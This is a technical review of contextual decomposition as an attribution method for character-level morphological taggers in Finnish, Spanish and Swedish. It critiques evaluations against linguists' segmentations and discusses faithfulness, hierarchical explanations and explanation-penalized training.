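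Known-answer tests can also use real words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) evaluates SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, on features inside a language model. If a method's scores are unrelated to the effects of changing the features, either the method or the evaluation may be at fault. The study therefore includes pairs of sentences that differ by a single sentiment word, so the direction of the change is known. Pairs such as *casas* and *casa* would allow a similar check of the Spanish tagger without an artificial character, which might behave differently from ordinary letters.

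### Known interactions

A planted pair would be the most useful addition to the Spanish experiment. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on artificial languages. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, whatever follows them. They trained a small LSTM until it classified every string correctly, then checked whether each method gave its highest interaction score to the first two symbols. Their measure is 1 if the correct pair always comes first and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

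The results depended heavily on how a method represented a missing symbol. When zeros replaced the symbol, the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to groups, reached 0.70, and removing both symbols reached 0.49. When the replacements came from valid strings, both methods reached 1.00. This matters for CD, which also treats a missing letter as zeros. In a test on English sentences with RoBERTa, a larger pretrained network, however, zeros gave some of the best results.

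Jumelet and Zuidema left CD out because its extensions for measuring interactions only handle those between adjacent groups of inputs. That reason does not apply to the Ghent algorithm, which accepts any set of positions.

For the character CNN, one could plant two artificial characters in the data and label a word singular only if it contains both. CD would probably give the correct pair the highest joint score, as it did for the earlier filter that responds only to *o* and *r* together. But the interaction score for that filter was slightly negative, so a test based on interactions would miss the pair.

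The network could also learn this rule without any filter that covers both characters. Suppose each character adds 2 to the singular score minus the plural score, and the output biases add −3. With one character, the difference is −1 and the network predicts "plural". With both, it is 1 and the network predicts "singular". CD would correctly give each character 2 and the pair 4, so the interaction would be zero even though the network predicts "singular" only when both characters are present.

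## Comparison with linguists' word segmentation

Godin and colleagues checked how often CD gives the highest score to the letters that linguists say express a feature, such as the final *s* of a Spanish plural. They used linguists' judgments because nobody knows in advance which letters a tagger relies on when it labels an ordinary word.

### The segmented words

The segmentations come from Silfverberg and Hulden (2017), *Automatic Morpheme Segmentation and Labeling in Universal Dependencies resources*. Universal Dependencies attaches its labels to whole words, and the paper presented an algorithm that works out which part of a word each label belongs to. Competent speakers of Finnish, Spanish and Swedish segmented 300 words per language by hand to test the algorithm. These were the first 300 words of running text, excluding punctuation and numbers, so common words repeat, leaving 253 different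 words for Finnish, 278 for Spanish and 172 for Swedish.

A segment can carry more than one label. In the Spanish participle *asignados* ("assigned", masculine plural), *asign* is the stem, *o* marks the masculine and *s* the plural, while *ad* marks both the participle and the past tense. Other labels are not marked by any letters, such as the singular in the English noun *dog*.

Godin and colleagues kept only the word-feature pairs in which the feature belongs to particular letters. *Económicas* yields two such pairs, one for gender and one for number. This left 278 pairs for Finnish, 340 for Spanish and 137 for Swedish.

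Silfverberg and Hulden describe all the segmented words as coming from the test sets, but the Ghent group found that the Finnish ones came from the first 515 lines of the training file. The group therefore removed the first 520 lines, up to the next sentence boundary, from the Finnish training data. These lines were only 0.3% of the data, so removing them should have had almost no effect on the tagger's accuracy.

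It is less clear whether the segmented words were new to the taggers, because a common word may also occur in other training sentences. The group filtered out duplicate words but does not say whether it did so across the training and test sets. A tagger that has memorized a word can use any letters that identify it, including those of the stem, so it would agree with the linguists less than it would on unfamiliar words.

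The segmentations also involve some judgment. Silfverberg and Hulden cite Spanish infinitives such as *hablar* ("to speak"). Traditional grammar divides it into *habl* and *ar*, since forms such as *hablé* ("I spoke") lack the *a*. But the *a* is present in *hablan* and *hablamos*, and their algorithm assigns it to the stem. They describe many of the algorithm's supposed errors in Spanish as linguistically defensible. They do not report how often two annotators would choose the same boundaries, so it is hard to say how closely a perfect method could match the segmentations.

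### Ranking sets of equal size

For each pair, the group used CD to calculate the contribution to the correct class of every set of characters the same length as the ground-truth segment. They then ranked the sets by contribution and counted how often the ground-truth segment came first, in the top two or in the top three.

One version of this test allowed only adjacent characters, and the other allowed any set of characters in the word. Neither included the word-boundary marks.

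The size of the segment and the choice of version greatly affect the difficulty. For a ten-letter word, a random ranking would succeed at these rates:

| Segment | Candidates | Number of sets | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | any | 10 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 letters | adjacent | 9 | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| 2 letters | any | 45 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| 3 letters | adjacent | 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
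| 3 letters | any | 120 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

The two versions are identical for one-letter segments. Any difference between their results must therefore come from longer segments.

The chance level is higher for short words, which are common in running text. In a three-letter word such as the Spanish article *las* ("the", feminine plural), any one-letter segment is always in the top three. Godin and colleagues do not report the average chance level for their words.

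A rule that always picks the end of the word would be a more demanding baseline, because all three languages put most of their grammatical markers there. That rule would find the *s* of *económicas* but miss the *a*. The paper does not include this baseline either, although it would show whether CD does more than favour endings.

### How often CD and the linguists agreed

Among adjacent sequences, the ground-truth segment was in the top two for 76% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the language and the tagger. When any set of characters was allowed, it was in the top two for more than 67% of the pairs for Spanish and Swedish and more than 50% for Finnish. CD matched the segmentation for at least half of the pairs in almost every combination of tagger and test version. Godin and colleagues plot the results for each tagger and rank but don't print the values.

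These results are far above chance for words of ordinary length, but they are less suitable for ranking the two taggers. At 80% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the 137 Swedish pairs and about 4 for the 340 Spanish pairs. The true margins are probably wider, because pairs from the same word are not independent.

The tagger may have used the right letters even though agreement is lower for arbitrary sets. For example, the Finnish *taloon* ("into the house") consists of *talo* ("house") and the case ending *on*. The ending's vowel copies the last vowel of the stem, so only the *n* stays the same from word to word. A tagger could rely entirely on the *n*, leaving the other letters with tiny, random scores.

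If any pair of letters is allowed, five of the fifteen pairs contain the *n*, and all five have nearly the same score, so the ending *on* comes first about 20% of the time. If the letters must be adjacent, *on* is the only pair that contains the *n*, so it comes first 100% of the time with the same tagger.

High agreement among adjacent sequences is therefore good evidence that the important letters lie in or near the right segment, but it doesn't show that the tagger uses the whole segment. The *n* is a sensible cue. Silfverberg and Hulden's own algorithm, which favors pairing each label with few different strings, often marked only the *n* as the ending of this case.

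The test also includes words that the tagger got wrong, because the group ranked contributions to the correct class for every annotated pair. The taggers' average accuracy on the full test sets was only 89% to 95%. When the tagger is wrong, the contribution to the correct class shows the evidence for a label it did not choose, so it does not explain the prediction. The group's published evaluation script lists both correct and incorrect predictions with the attributions, so a rerun could separate the two.

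### Three example words

Godin and colleagues show the scores for one word in each language. Both taggers predicted the past tense of *olivat* correctly.

| Word | Feature | Ground-truth segment | Highest score in the CNN | Highest score in the BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gratuita* (Spanish, "free") | feminine | a | a | a |
| *kronor* (Swedish, the currency) | plural | or | o, r | k, r |
| *olivat* (Finnish, "were") | past tense | i | i | v |

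*Gratuita*, the simplest case, has one *a* in the stem and one at the end, and both taggers gave the final *a* the highest score. Pooling discards positions, but the CNN's wider filters can still distinguish the two *a*s by their neighbouring characters.

In *kronor*, the segment is the ending *or*, one of fifteen possible letter pairs. It ranked first for the CNN and second for the BiLSTM, behind the pair made up of the initial *k* and final *r*. When any pair is allowed, the BiLSTM therefore fails if the segment must rank first but passes if it only has to be in the top two. When only adjacent pairs are allowed, the BiLSTM passes both tests, because *k* and the final *r* are not adjacent.

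The group concludes that the BiLSTM treated the interaction between a stem letter and a suffix letter as more important than the one between two suffix letters. The ranking doesn't support this, because it is based on joint scores rather than interaction scores. If *r* alone scored 4, *k* 0.9 and *o* 0.8, with no interactions, the pair of *k* and *r* would score 4.9 and rank above the ending *or*, which would score 4.8. The paper shows the pairs' scores only as colours on a scale from −5.5 to 5.5, so it is also unclear how close the two pairs were.

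CD may also give high scores to the first and last letters partly because of the BiLSTM's architecture. Leaving aside the boundary marks, the forward LSTM reads the final *r* last, and the backward LSTM reads the initial *k* last. Information from other letters passes through more forget gates before it reaches the final states. Running CD on an untrained BiLSTM would show how strong this effect is, but the group did not do so.

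*Olivat*, the most interesting of the three words, consists of the stem *ol*, the past-tense marker *i* and the third person plural ending *vat*. The *v* can't distinguish past from present, since the present form *ovat* ("are") has it too. At first sight, either the BiLSTM seems to have predicted the tense correctly from an uninformative letter, or CD seems to have attributed the prediction to the wrong letter.

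The tagger also has to decide whether a word has a tense at all. The possible values are past, present and NA, and the most common, presumably NA, accounts for 89% of words in the Finnish test set. The ending *vat* is good evidence that a word is a verb with a tense, so a *v* can raise the score for "past" without favouring it over "present". The linguist marked the letter that distinguishes past from present, whereas a letter's contribution to the class "past" also includes evidence against NA.

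The letter's contributions to all three classes would show whether this happened. If the *v* added about as much to "present" as to "past", the *i* could still have determined which of the two tenses the model chose. The group shows only the contributions to "past". Ranking by the difference between the correct class and the closest competing class would be nearer to what the linguists annotated.

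### Plausibility and faithfulness

A mismatch such as the one in *olivat* has several possible causes, and the comparison with linguists' segmentation can't show which one is responsible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

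An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. If a tagger labels *casas* ("houses") plural because of its stem, an explanation that highlights the final *s* is plausible but unfaithful, and one that highlights the stem is faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it.

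They recommend testing faithfulness without human judgments of an explanation's quality or human-provided correct answers. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, since they would not need it if they already understood the model. Correct answers reflect what people think the model *should* do, so using them also favours plausible explanations.

By this standard, the comparison with segmentations measures plausibility. Godin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the taggers discover linguistic rules, so a linguist's annotation is the right reference. But the answer also depends on how accurately CD describes the tagger. A match normally requires that the tagger rely on the annotated letters and that CD correctly identify this reliance. Agreement of 80% could mean that the tagger always relies on those letters and CD is right 80% of the time, or that the tagger relies on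 them in 80% of cases and CD is always right.

The comparison still provides some evidence about CD. If CD's rankings were random, agreement would be close to chance whatever the taggers had learned. A tagger's only input is the letters, so one that ignored endings would probably do badly on words it had not seen in training. High agreement is therefore expected from a faithful method applied to a good tagger, but also from a method that favours endings in any network, which is why the missing baseline matters.

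Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. CD fails this test, as the earlier example of shifted embeddings showed.

The assumption that two networks must use the same letters if they always agree is too strict for comparing the CNN with the BiLSTM, because networks could make the same predictions from different letters. Even under that assumption, the different explanations of *olivat* aren't evidence against CD, because the two taggers don't always agree.

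Another assumption is that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. This would be easy to test on words with the same ending. If contextual decomposition ranked the *i* highest in some Finnish past-tense verbs ending in *ivat* and the *v* highest in others, although the tagger labelled them all correctly, the difference would need explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such tests are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, and that they are difficult to apply to text because a letter can't be changed by a small amount.

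The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. It underlies erasure tests, which remove the highest-scoring parts and check whether the prediction changes, or keep only those parts and check whether it stays. For *olivat*, one could blank the *v* and the *i* in turn. If blanking the *i* changed the BiLSTM's label to "present" while blanking the *v* changed nothing, the high score of the *v* would misrepresent why the tagger chose "past". Such a test has the usual problems of occlusion, but it doesn't require a linguist. The group did not run one on the segmented words.

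Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful for every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses some information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. This suits CD, which might be reliable enough for Spanish gender in the CNN, which has one layer of filters, but unreliable for Finnish tense in the BiLSTM, where CD also has to divide the effects of gates.

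Later research has measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) tested several methods on two multilingual networks that judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. The methods differed widely in faithfulness. To measure plausibility, the paper compared their scores with highlighted words, which it extracted for the English sentences and transferred to other languages through word alignments. People checked only a subset of these highlights. No single method performed best overall. Plausibility is therefore a poor substitute for a direct test of faithfulness.

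Godin and colleagues tested only CD on the segmented words, so their results do not show that it finds the linguists' segments more often than other methods. The same sets of letters could be ranked by occlusion or by summing their gradient-times-input scores. For the CNN, this sum might rank them much as CD does, since the two methods give identical shares in any winning window where no term is negative. If these simpler methods agreed with the linguists equally often, the high agreement would reflect the taggers more than CD.

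## A survey of the character patterns the taggers learned

The linguists' segments ranked first less often when any set of letters could be ranked against them, so Godin and colleagues looked at which letters ranked first instead. They chose one class per language: the past tense in Finnish, the feminine gender in Spanish and the plural in Swedish. For every test word in the class that the tagger labelled correctly, they used CD to find the single character, the pair and the set of three with the highest positive contribution to that class. They then counted how often each pattern ranked first.

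This survey covers the full test sets, not just the hand-segmented words. It also allows word-boundary marks, so `a$` can be selected as a pair. In the table, each underscore stands for one skipped character, so `v_t` matches the *v* and *t* of *vat*.

| Class | Characters in the set | CNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish past | 1 | `i` 71%, `t` 8%, `s` 6%, `o` 5% | `i` 69%, `t` 22%, `v` 4%, `a` 2% |
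| | 2 | `ui` 12%, `si` 11%, `ti` 11%, `oi` 9% | `ti` 13%, `t_i` 12%, `v_t` 9%, `ui` 6% |
| | 3 | `a__ui` 3%, `tii` 3%, `iv__$` 2%, `ui__t` 2% | `tti` 8%, `iv_t` 5%, `t__ti` 3%, `sti` 3% |
| Spanish feminine | 1 | `a` 77%, `ó` 14%, `n` 4%, `d` 3% | `a` 69%, `i` 16%, `d` 6%, `e` 4% |
| | 2 | `a$` 34%, `as` 20%, `da` 8%, `ió` 7% | `as` 23%, `a$` 13%, `ad` 7%, `ia` 5% |
| | 3 | `dad` 5%, `da$` 4%, `a_ió` 4%, `sió` 2% | `ia$` 4%, `ad$` 3%, `da$` 3%, `ca$` 2% |
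| Swedish plural | 1 | `n` 21%, `a` 18%, `r` 15%, `d` 5% | `n` 25%, `r` 19%, `a` 14%, `g` 7% |
| | 2 | `rn` 8%, `na` 5%, `or` 4%, `er` 3% | `na` 13%, `a__r` 4%, `or` 3%, `n__r` 3% |
| | 3 | `rna` 7%, `arn` 3%, `iga` 2%, `n_ar` 2% | `iga` 5%, `rna` 3%, `ner` 1%, `der` 1% |

The percentages are based on word counts and ignore the size of the scores. A letter that ranks first counts the same whether its margin is narrow or wide, and a letter that always ranks second never appears.

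The sets of three vary much more than the single letters. The four most frequent sets cover only 10% to 19% of the words for every language and tagger. This is partly because the survey requires exactly three characters. If one or two letters supply most of the score, the third can be any letter that adds a little more, and that letter varies from word to word.

The survey also gives no base rate, such as how often *i* would win if the ranking were random. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out a similar gap in tests of whether a language model's tokens (words or pieces of words) encode their letters. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an *e* than a three-letter one, so a classifier can score well by detecting length. The Finnish *i* wins far too often for chance to explain, but a base rate would help in judging patterns that win in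 2% or 3% of words.

### Finnish past tense

Finnish forms the past tense by adding *i* to the verb, sometimes with an *s* before it, as in *tiesi* ("knew"). Both taggers rely on the *i* in about 70% of the words. The pair *si* ranks first in 11% of words for the CNN but is not among the BiLSTM's four most frequent pairs. The BiLSTM relies on *t* more than the CNN does.

Godin and colleagues note that the BiLSTM combines the past-tense *i* with the third person plural ending *vat* in the pattern `iv_t`, as in *olivat*. The CNN's pattern `iv__$` fits the same words but uses the end mark instead of the *t*, so this combination does not distinguish the two architectures. The letters of the person ending, such as the *v* in *olivat*, may help mainly by showing that the word is a verb with a tense.

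One of the paper's examples for the CNN, *meidät*, means "us" and has no tense, so it should not appear in a count of correctly labelled past-tense words. Its inclusion may be a slip in the choice of examples or a mistake in the annotated data.

### Spanish feminine gender

The letter *a* is the character that contributes most to the prediction in 77% of feminine words for the CNN and 69% for the BiLSTM. The pair `a$` occurs only in words that end in *a*, and the corresponding pair in plurals such as *firmas* ("signatures") is *as*. One of these two pairs contributes more than any other pair in 54% of words for the CNN and 36% for the BiLSTM.

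This is a sensible cue. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) notes that almost all Spanish nouns ending in *-a* are feminine, while those ending in *-o* are usually masculine.

But many feminine nouns do not end in *a*. Godin and colleagues cite a 1984 study of Spanish nouns that lists *d* and *ión* as typical feminine endings, and the taggers learned at least part of each. The BiLSTM learned `ad$`, as in *ciudad* ("city"), and the CNN learned *dad* and the *ió* of *precisión* ("precision").

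The taggers may use different letters of the ending *ión*. The CNN's top letter is *ó* in 14% of words. The BiLSTM's top letter is *i* in 16% of words, and *ó* is not among its four most common. But some of those *i*s must come from words such as *tolerancia* ("tolerance"), and the published counts do not show how many.

### Swedish plural

No letter dominates in Swedish, which has several plural endings: *or*, *ar*, *er* or *r*, and *n*. Both taggers found *or*, but patterns with *na* are more frequent. In *krafterna* ("the forces"), *kraft* is the stem, *er* marks the plural and *na* means "the". Godin and colleagues explain that *na* occurs only after *or*, *ar* or *(e)r*, so it also shows that the word is plural. The taggers often combine the two endings, as in *rna*.

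A linguist would mark only *er* as the plural, but *na* is just as good a cue, so a tagger that relied on *na* would disagree with the linguist in the earlier comparison. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the tagger relying on other letters that are equally good cues, rather than from an error by the tagger or by CD.

The pattern *iga*, which the paper does not discuss, probably comes from adjectives such as *viktiga* ("important"). It is a less reliable cue because Swedish also uses this form in definite singular phrases.

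### The case of *gusta*

The CNN relies heavily on a final *a* to label words feminine, but it does more than check for that letter. Some Spanish words end in *a* without being feminine, like *gusta* ("likes"), a verb form with no gender. Godin and colleagues tested the CNN on all such words in the test set. It wrongly labelled 44 of them feminine and correctly rejected that label for the other 199 (82%), which it labelled masculine or NA.

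The researchers searched every possible set of characters in each word for the highest and lowest contribution to the class "feminine". They compared these scores across groups of words with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. The appendix includes a third group, the 219 feminine words ending in *a* that the CNN labelled correctly. The table gives the p-values for each pair of groups, adjusted for multiple comparisons.

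| Groups compared | Highest contribution | Lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly feminine (44) and correctly rejected (199) | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Correctly feminine (219) and wrongly feminine (44) | < 0.001 | 0.585 |
| Correctly feminine (219) and correctly rejected (199) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The group concludes that the CNN rejects a word when the negative evidence outweighs the positive evidence of `a$`. In *gusta*, the strongest positive evidence is for "feminine", but the stem *gust* counts against it, and the CNN correctly predicts NA.

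The three groups contain 462 words, almost half of the 956 unique words in the Spanish test set, which seems far too many for words ending in *a*. This analysis may have counted repeated words, in which case the observations are not independent and the p-values are less reliable.

### Whether negative evidence decides the label

The key comparison, between the words that the CNN wrongly accepted and those it rejected, has an adjusted p-value of 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Godin and colleagues call it borderline, but they state their conclusion without that uncertainty. If they used the Bonferroni method, a strict adjustment that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, the unadjusted value would be about 0.023. The paper gives no averages or effect sizes, so the size of the difference is unknown.

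The test found no difference in positive scores between the two groups of non-feminine words (p = 1.000), but this does not show that the scores are equal, and one of the groups had just 44 words. Feminine words had different positive scores from both groups, so the CNN's positive evidence is not simply a fixed amount for every final *a*.

Another problem is that each score is an extreme over all sets of characters. If the letters' contributions roughly add up, the lowest-scoring set is all the letters with negative contributions. Longer words have more letters to include, so they would tend to have lower minimums even if their stems were no less "feminine". The paper does not report the word lengths in each group. It also does not report which letters made up the lowest-scoring sets, so *gusta* is the only evidence that those sets tend to be verb stems.

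Some difference in the negative scores is also to be expected from arithmetic. If contributions add up, then

feminine score = highest contribution + lowest contribution + biases

If the biases are zero and the highest contribution in each of two words is 4, feminine scores of 3 and 1 require lowest contributions of −1 and −3. Words that the CNN rejects will usually have lower feminine scores than words it accepts, so if the positive parts are similar, the negative parts must differ. The test found no difference on the positive side, which is the more informative result but also the one that a small group weakens most.

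The CNN chooses the class with the highest score, however, so the feminine score alone does not determine the label. The CNN could label a verb NA because its stem raises the NA score, even if nothing in the verb lowers the feminine score.

The distinction between evidence for NA and evidence against "feminine" has no fixed meaning in this network. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same weights to every class in the last layer leaves all predictions unchanged. Such an addition could change the contributions of *gust* from −2 for "feminine" and 1 for NA to 0 and 3, which removes the negative evidence while keeping the difference of 3. The lowest contributions also depend on the attribution rule, since generalized CD gives a letter no negative share at the ReLU.

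Comparing "feminine" with its closest competing class would be a better test, as it would for *olivat*. Pairs of similar words, such as *gusta* and the feminine adjective *justa* ("fair"), would also help. These two differ only in their first letter, so if the CNN labels both correctly, its decision must depend on windows that contain that letter.

*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) provides independent evidence that convolutional networks use negative cues. The networks it studied read reviews word by word and also use max-pooling. Jacovi et al. split each filter's sum into one term per word, as CD does in its first step, and found that filters often suppress negated versions of the phrases they detect. This makes the explanation of *gusta* more plausible. But the stem *gust* may instead activate filters with negative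 weights for "feminine", and its total contribution does not show which happened.

Jacovi and colleagues also found that many pooled values are accidental: a phrase is selected only because nothing else in the text scores higher. On movie reviews, discarding about 44% of the pooled values slightly improved accuracy. CD's contribution scores include every pooled value, so if the character CNN behaves similarly, part of each score comes from filters that matched nothing relevant.

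### Other studies of what character models learn

Studies of individual units inside character networks also find that word endings matter. In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) trained LSTM taggers for 24 languages and measured how much each unit's activity reveals about a word's part of speech. In English, 80% of the most informative units belonged to the backward LSTM, which reads the suffix first. The share was about two thirds in Spanish and Swedish. In Coptic, which mostly uses prefixes, 71% belonged to the forward LSTM.

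Pinter and colleagues also found that units carried more information in agglutinative languages, which build words from a chain of distinct endings or prefixes. The pattern is loose, since Irish is not agglutinative but scored second highest. Finnish was not in the study. Their measure identifies useful units but not the letters those units respond to, so it supports the claim that endings matter in general, but not the claim that particular patterns such as `a$` do.

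The methods also show that the patterns the networks learn often don't match the units linguists use. The Ghent tagger was modelled on a CNN by Kim and colleagues, who had expected each filter to detect a different morpheme (a meaningful part of a word, such as a stem or an ending). They found that the letter sequences that most strongly activated the filters were generally not valid morphemes, although the network's combined output did separate prefixes from suffixes. This is compatible with the Ghent survey because CD adds up the contributions of 525 filters, so it can give a high score to an ending that no single filter detects.

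Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, studied an LSTM that predicts the next character of English text. One of its units responded at the ends of words and morphemes, and another responded just before *-ion* and its variants. They trained a second network to find morpheme boundaries from the LSTM's internal states. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 68.9 for boundaries where a word could have ended, as in *drink+ing*, but only 27.6 for others, such as *dis+like*. The LSTM seems to have learned about morphemes mainly from where words end. This may not require spaces between words, since Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, found that networks trained on text without them still partly learned to track word boundaries.

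Networks can also reach high accuracy using patterns that no grammar lists. Listo Zec and Mogren (2023), in *Grammatical gender in Swedish is predictable using recurrent neural networks*, predicted the gender of Swedish nouns with high accuracy from their letters alone, although the Swedish Academy describes gender as largely independent of a noun's structure. A network can also learn a pattern without using it as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested networks on Spanish verbs whose "I" form and present subjunctive share an irregular stem, as in *tengo* and *tenga*. Some networks learned the pattern, but none extended it to the test items as Spanish speakers did.

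Current language models process tokens instead of letters, yet they store some information about spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal states of 16 models. In all of them, the classifiers could identify a word's first and last letters better than a baseline that used facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), however, reports that a linear classifier could not extract the letters from embeddings. It tested each position in a token, which is harder than finding the last letter of a word, so the two results do not directly conflict.

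A classifier can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested directly whether models use phonological information to choose between *a* and *an*. They found a single direction in the embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. Fitted on ordinary words such as *apple* and *banana*, it correctly classified at least 95% of the exceptions, such as *hour* and *university*, in each of three models. They then created artificial tokens and changed only their position along this direction, which shifted the models' preference from *a* to *an*. The *gusta* analysis only compares scores for existing words, so it can't show that changing the stem would change the label.

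## Tests of the decomposition in other networks

Other researchers have used CD scores to change a network, to decide which parts of it to remove, and to help a person choose between two networks. Godin and colleagues did none of these. The tests used networks for images, sentences and medical reports, and each could have failed in a way that a comparison of scores can't. But the groups used several versions of the CD rules, and some of their changes to the rules solve problems that a network with one layer of filters doesn't have.

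### Building a hierarchy of groups

Even a short review contains too many groups of words for a reader to inspect. Singh and colleagues therefore used generalized CD to select a few groups, in a procedure they call agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD):

1. Score every word, or every small patch of an image, separately.
2. Add the groups that rank near the top to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or patch, and rank the extended group by how much its score exceeds that of the original group.
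4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the hierarchy includes every word. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the remaining groups.

Singh and colleagues call the difference in step 3 an interaction score, but unlike the one defined earlier, it includes the added word's own score. If "great" scores 3 alone and has no interaction with "film", adding it to "film" still gives a difference of 3. The hierarchy can therefore group words because one of them scores highly alone, even if they don't interact.

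In one example, a sentiment LSTM wrongly classified a negative review as positive. ACD correctly scored a phrase praising the cast as positive and a phrase calling the film ordinary as negative. The score became wrongly positive only when the two phrases merged, so the error came from how the LSTM combined them.

Such a search is less necessary for a character tagger, because a program can score all 1,023 sets of letters in a ten-letter word. ACD would also miss some of the patterns in the Ghent survey, because it adds only neighbouring letters and so could never select the *v* and *t* of *vat* without the *a*.

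### Choosing the better network

Singh and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations to identify the more accurate of two networks. The participants were eleven graduate students at the researchers' university who had taken a machine learning class. The researchers copied each network and scrambled some of the copy's weights, which lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% for movie reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% for handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 42.8% to 32.3% for ImageNet.

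Each question covered two inputs, one that only the better network had classified correctly and one that only the weaker network had. This meant students couldn't succeed by picking whichever network was right. They answered three questions for each combination of task and explanation method.

On the reviews, students did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients or occlusion, but not significantly better than with the original CD, so the advantage may come mostly from CD's scores rather than the hierarchy. On the digits, all the methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, students beat random guessing only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was only suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

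Eleven students each answered three questions, giving only 33 answers per method and task. If half the answers are correct, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points, even before accounting for correlation between answers from the same student.

The students also ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the better network. ACD ranked significantly above all the others on reviews and ImageNet (p < 0.005), but on digits it ranked significantly above only occlusion. Trust is weaker evidence than a correct choice between networks, because a plausible explanation can increase trust even if it isn't faithful.

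### Altered images

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. Singh and colleagues applied five such attacks to the digit CNN and ranked each image's pixels, before and after the attack, by the order in which they joined the ACD hierarchy. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.76, depending on the attack. When they built the hierarchy with occlusion scores instead, the average correlation was 0.13 to 0.26.

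"Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions" concludes that ACD's hierarchy captures fundamental features of an image and largely ignores noise. ACD's rankings are clearly more stable than those from occlusion, but stability isn't always desirable here. The attack changed the network's prediction, so a faithful explanation should also reveal what changed it. The correlations don't settle whether ACD revealed this, because pixels can keep the same order while their scores change.

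Swapping one letter in a word is a large change and may also alter the correct label. A closer equivalent would be to change a stem letter that should not affect the label and check whether the ranking of the other letters stays the same.

### Training a network to ignore a false cue

If a contribution score measures how much a network relies on a cue, forcing the score down during training should make the network rely on the cue less. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tested this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The paper describes the scores in the general form that Singh and colleagues had introduced for any network, without listing the rules for each layer.

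CDEP adds a second term to the error that training minimizes:

error = Σᵢ −log pᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σ_S |β(i, S) − target(i, S)|

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of input i. For the second term, a softmax converts the CD scores to the scale of probabilities. The term then compares the score of each chosen set S with a target that the user specifies, which is zero for a cue that the network should ignore. The weight of this term is λ.

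Earlier methods penalized gradients instead, which requires calculating the gradient of a gradient. CD calculates its scores during the forward pass, so ordinary training can adjust them with only a little extra memory.

Rieger and colleagues planted false cues in training data and measured accuracy on test data in which the cues no longer helped. In the table, "squared gradients" and "expected gradients" are two earlier penalties.

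| Task | False cue | No penalty | CDEP | Squared gradients | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | colour | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Digits | grey patch in a corner | 60.1% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Reviews | "text" or "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% | – | – |
| Reviews | "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Reviews | "he" or "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% | – | – |

In the colour task, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. The group penalized the scores of single pixels, since one pixel has a colour but no shape. CDEP was the only method to beat the 10% expected from guessing, but its 31% accuracy is still poor for a task in which ordinary networks exceed 97%. Reliance on the grey patch was easier to remove, and the gradient penalties removed it as well as CDEP did.

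The group also trained VGG-16 to recognize skin cancer. About half of the benign images in the data contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. The AUC is the probability that a malignant image gets a higher cancer score than a benign one. Leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.88, so the practical gain was small. The squared-gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75, but memory limits had forced the group to use small batches and try fewer settings.

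The accuracy figures matter more than the scores because a network could in principle satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour, by reducing β and increasing γ by the same amount. Accuracy improved when the cue no longer helped, so the scores must have tracked at least part of the network's reliance on the cue. This doesn't show that the scores are the right size, or that CD's rules are better than others that also give a planted cue a high score.

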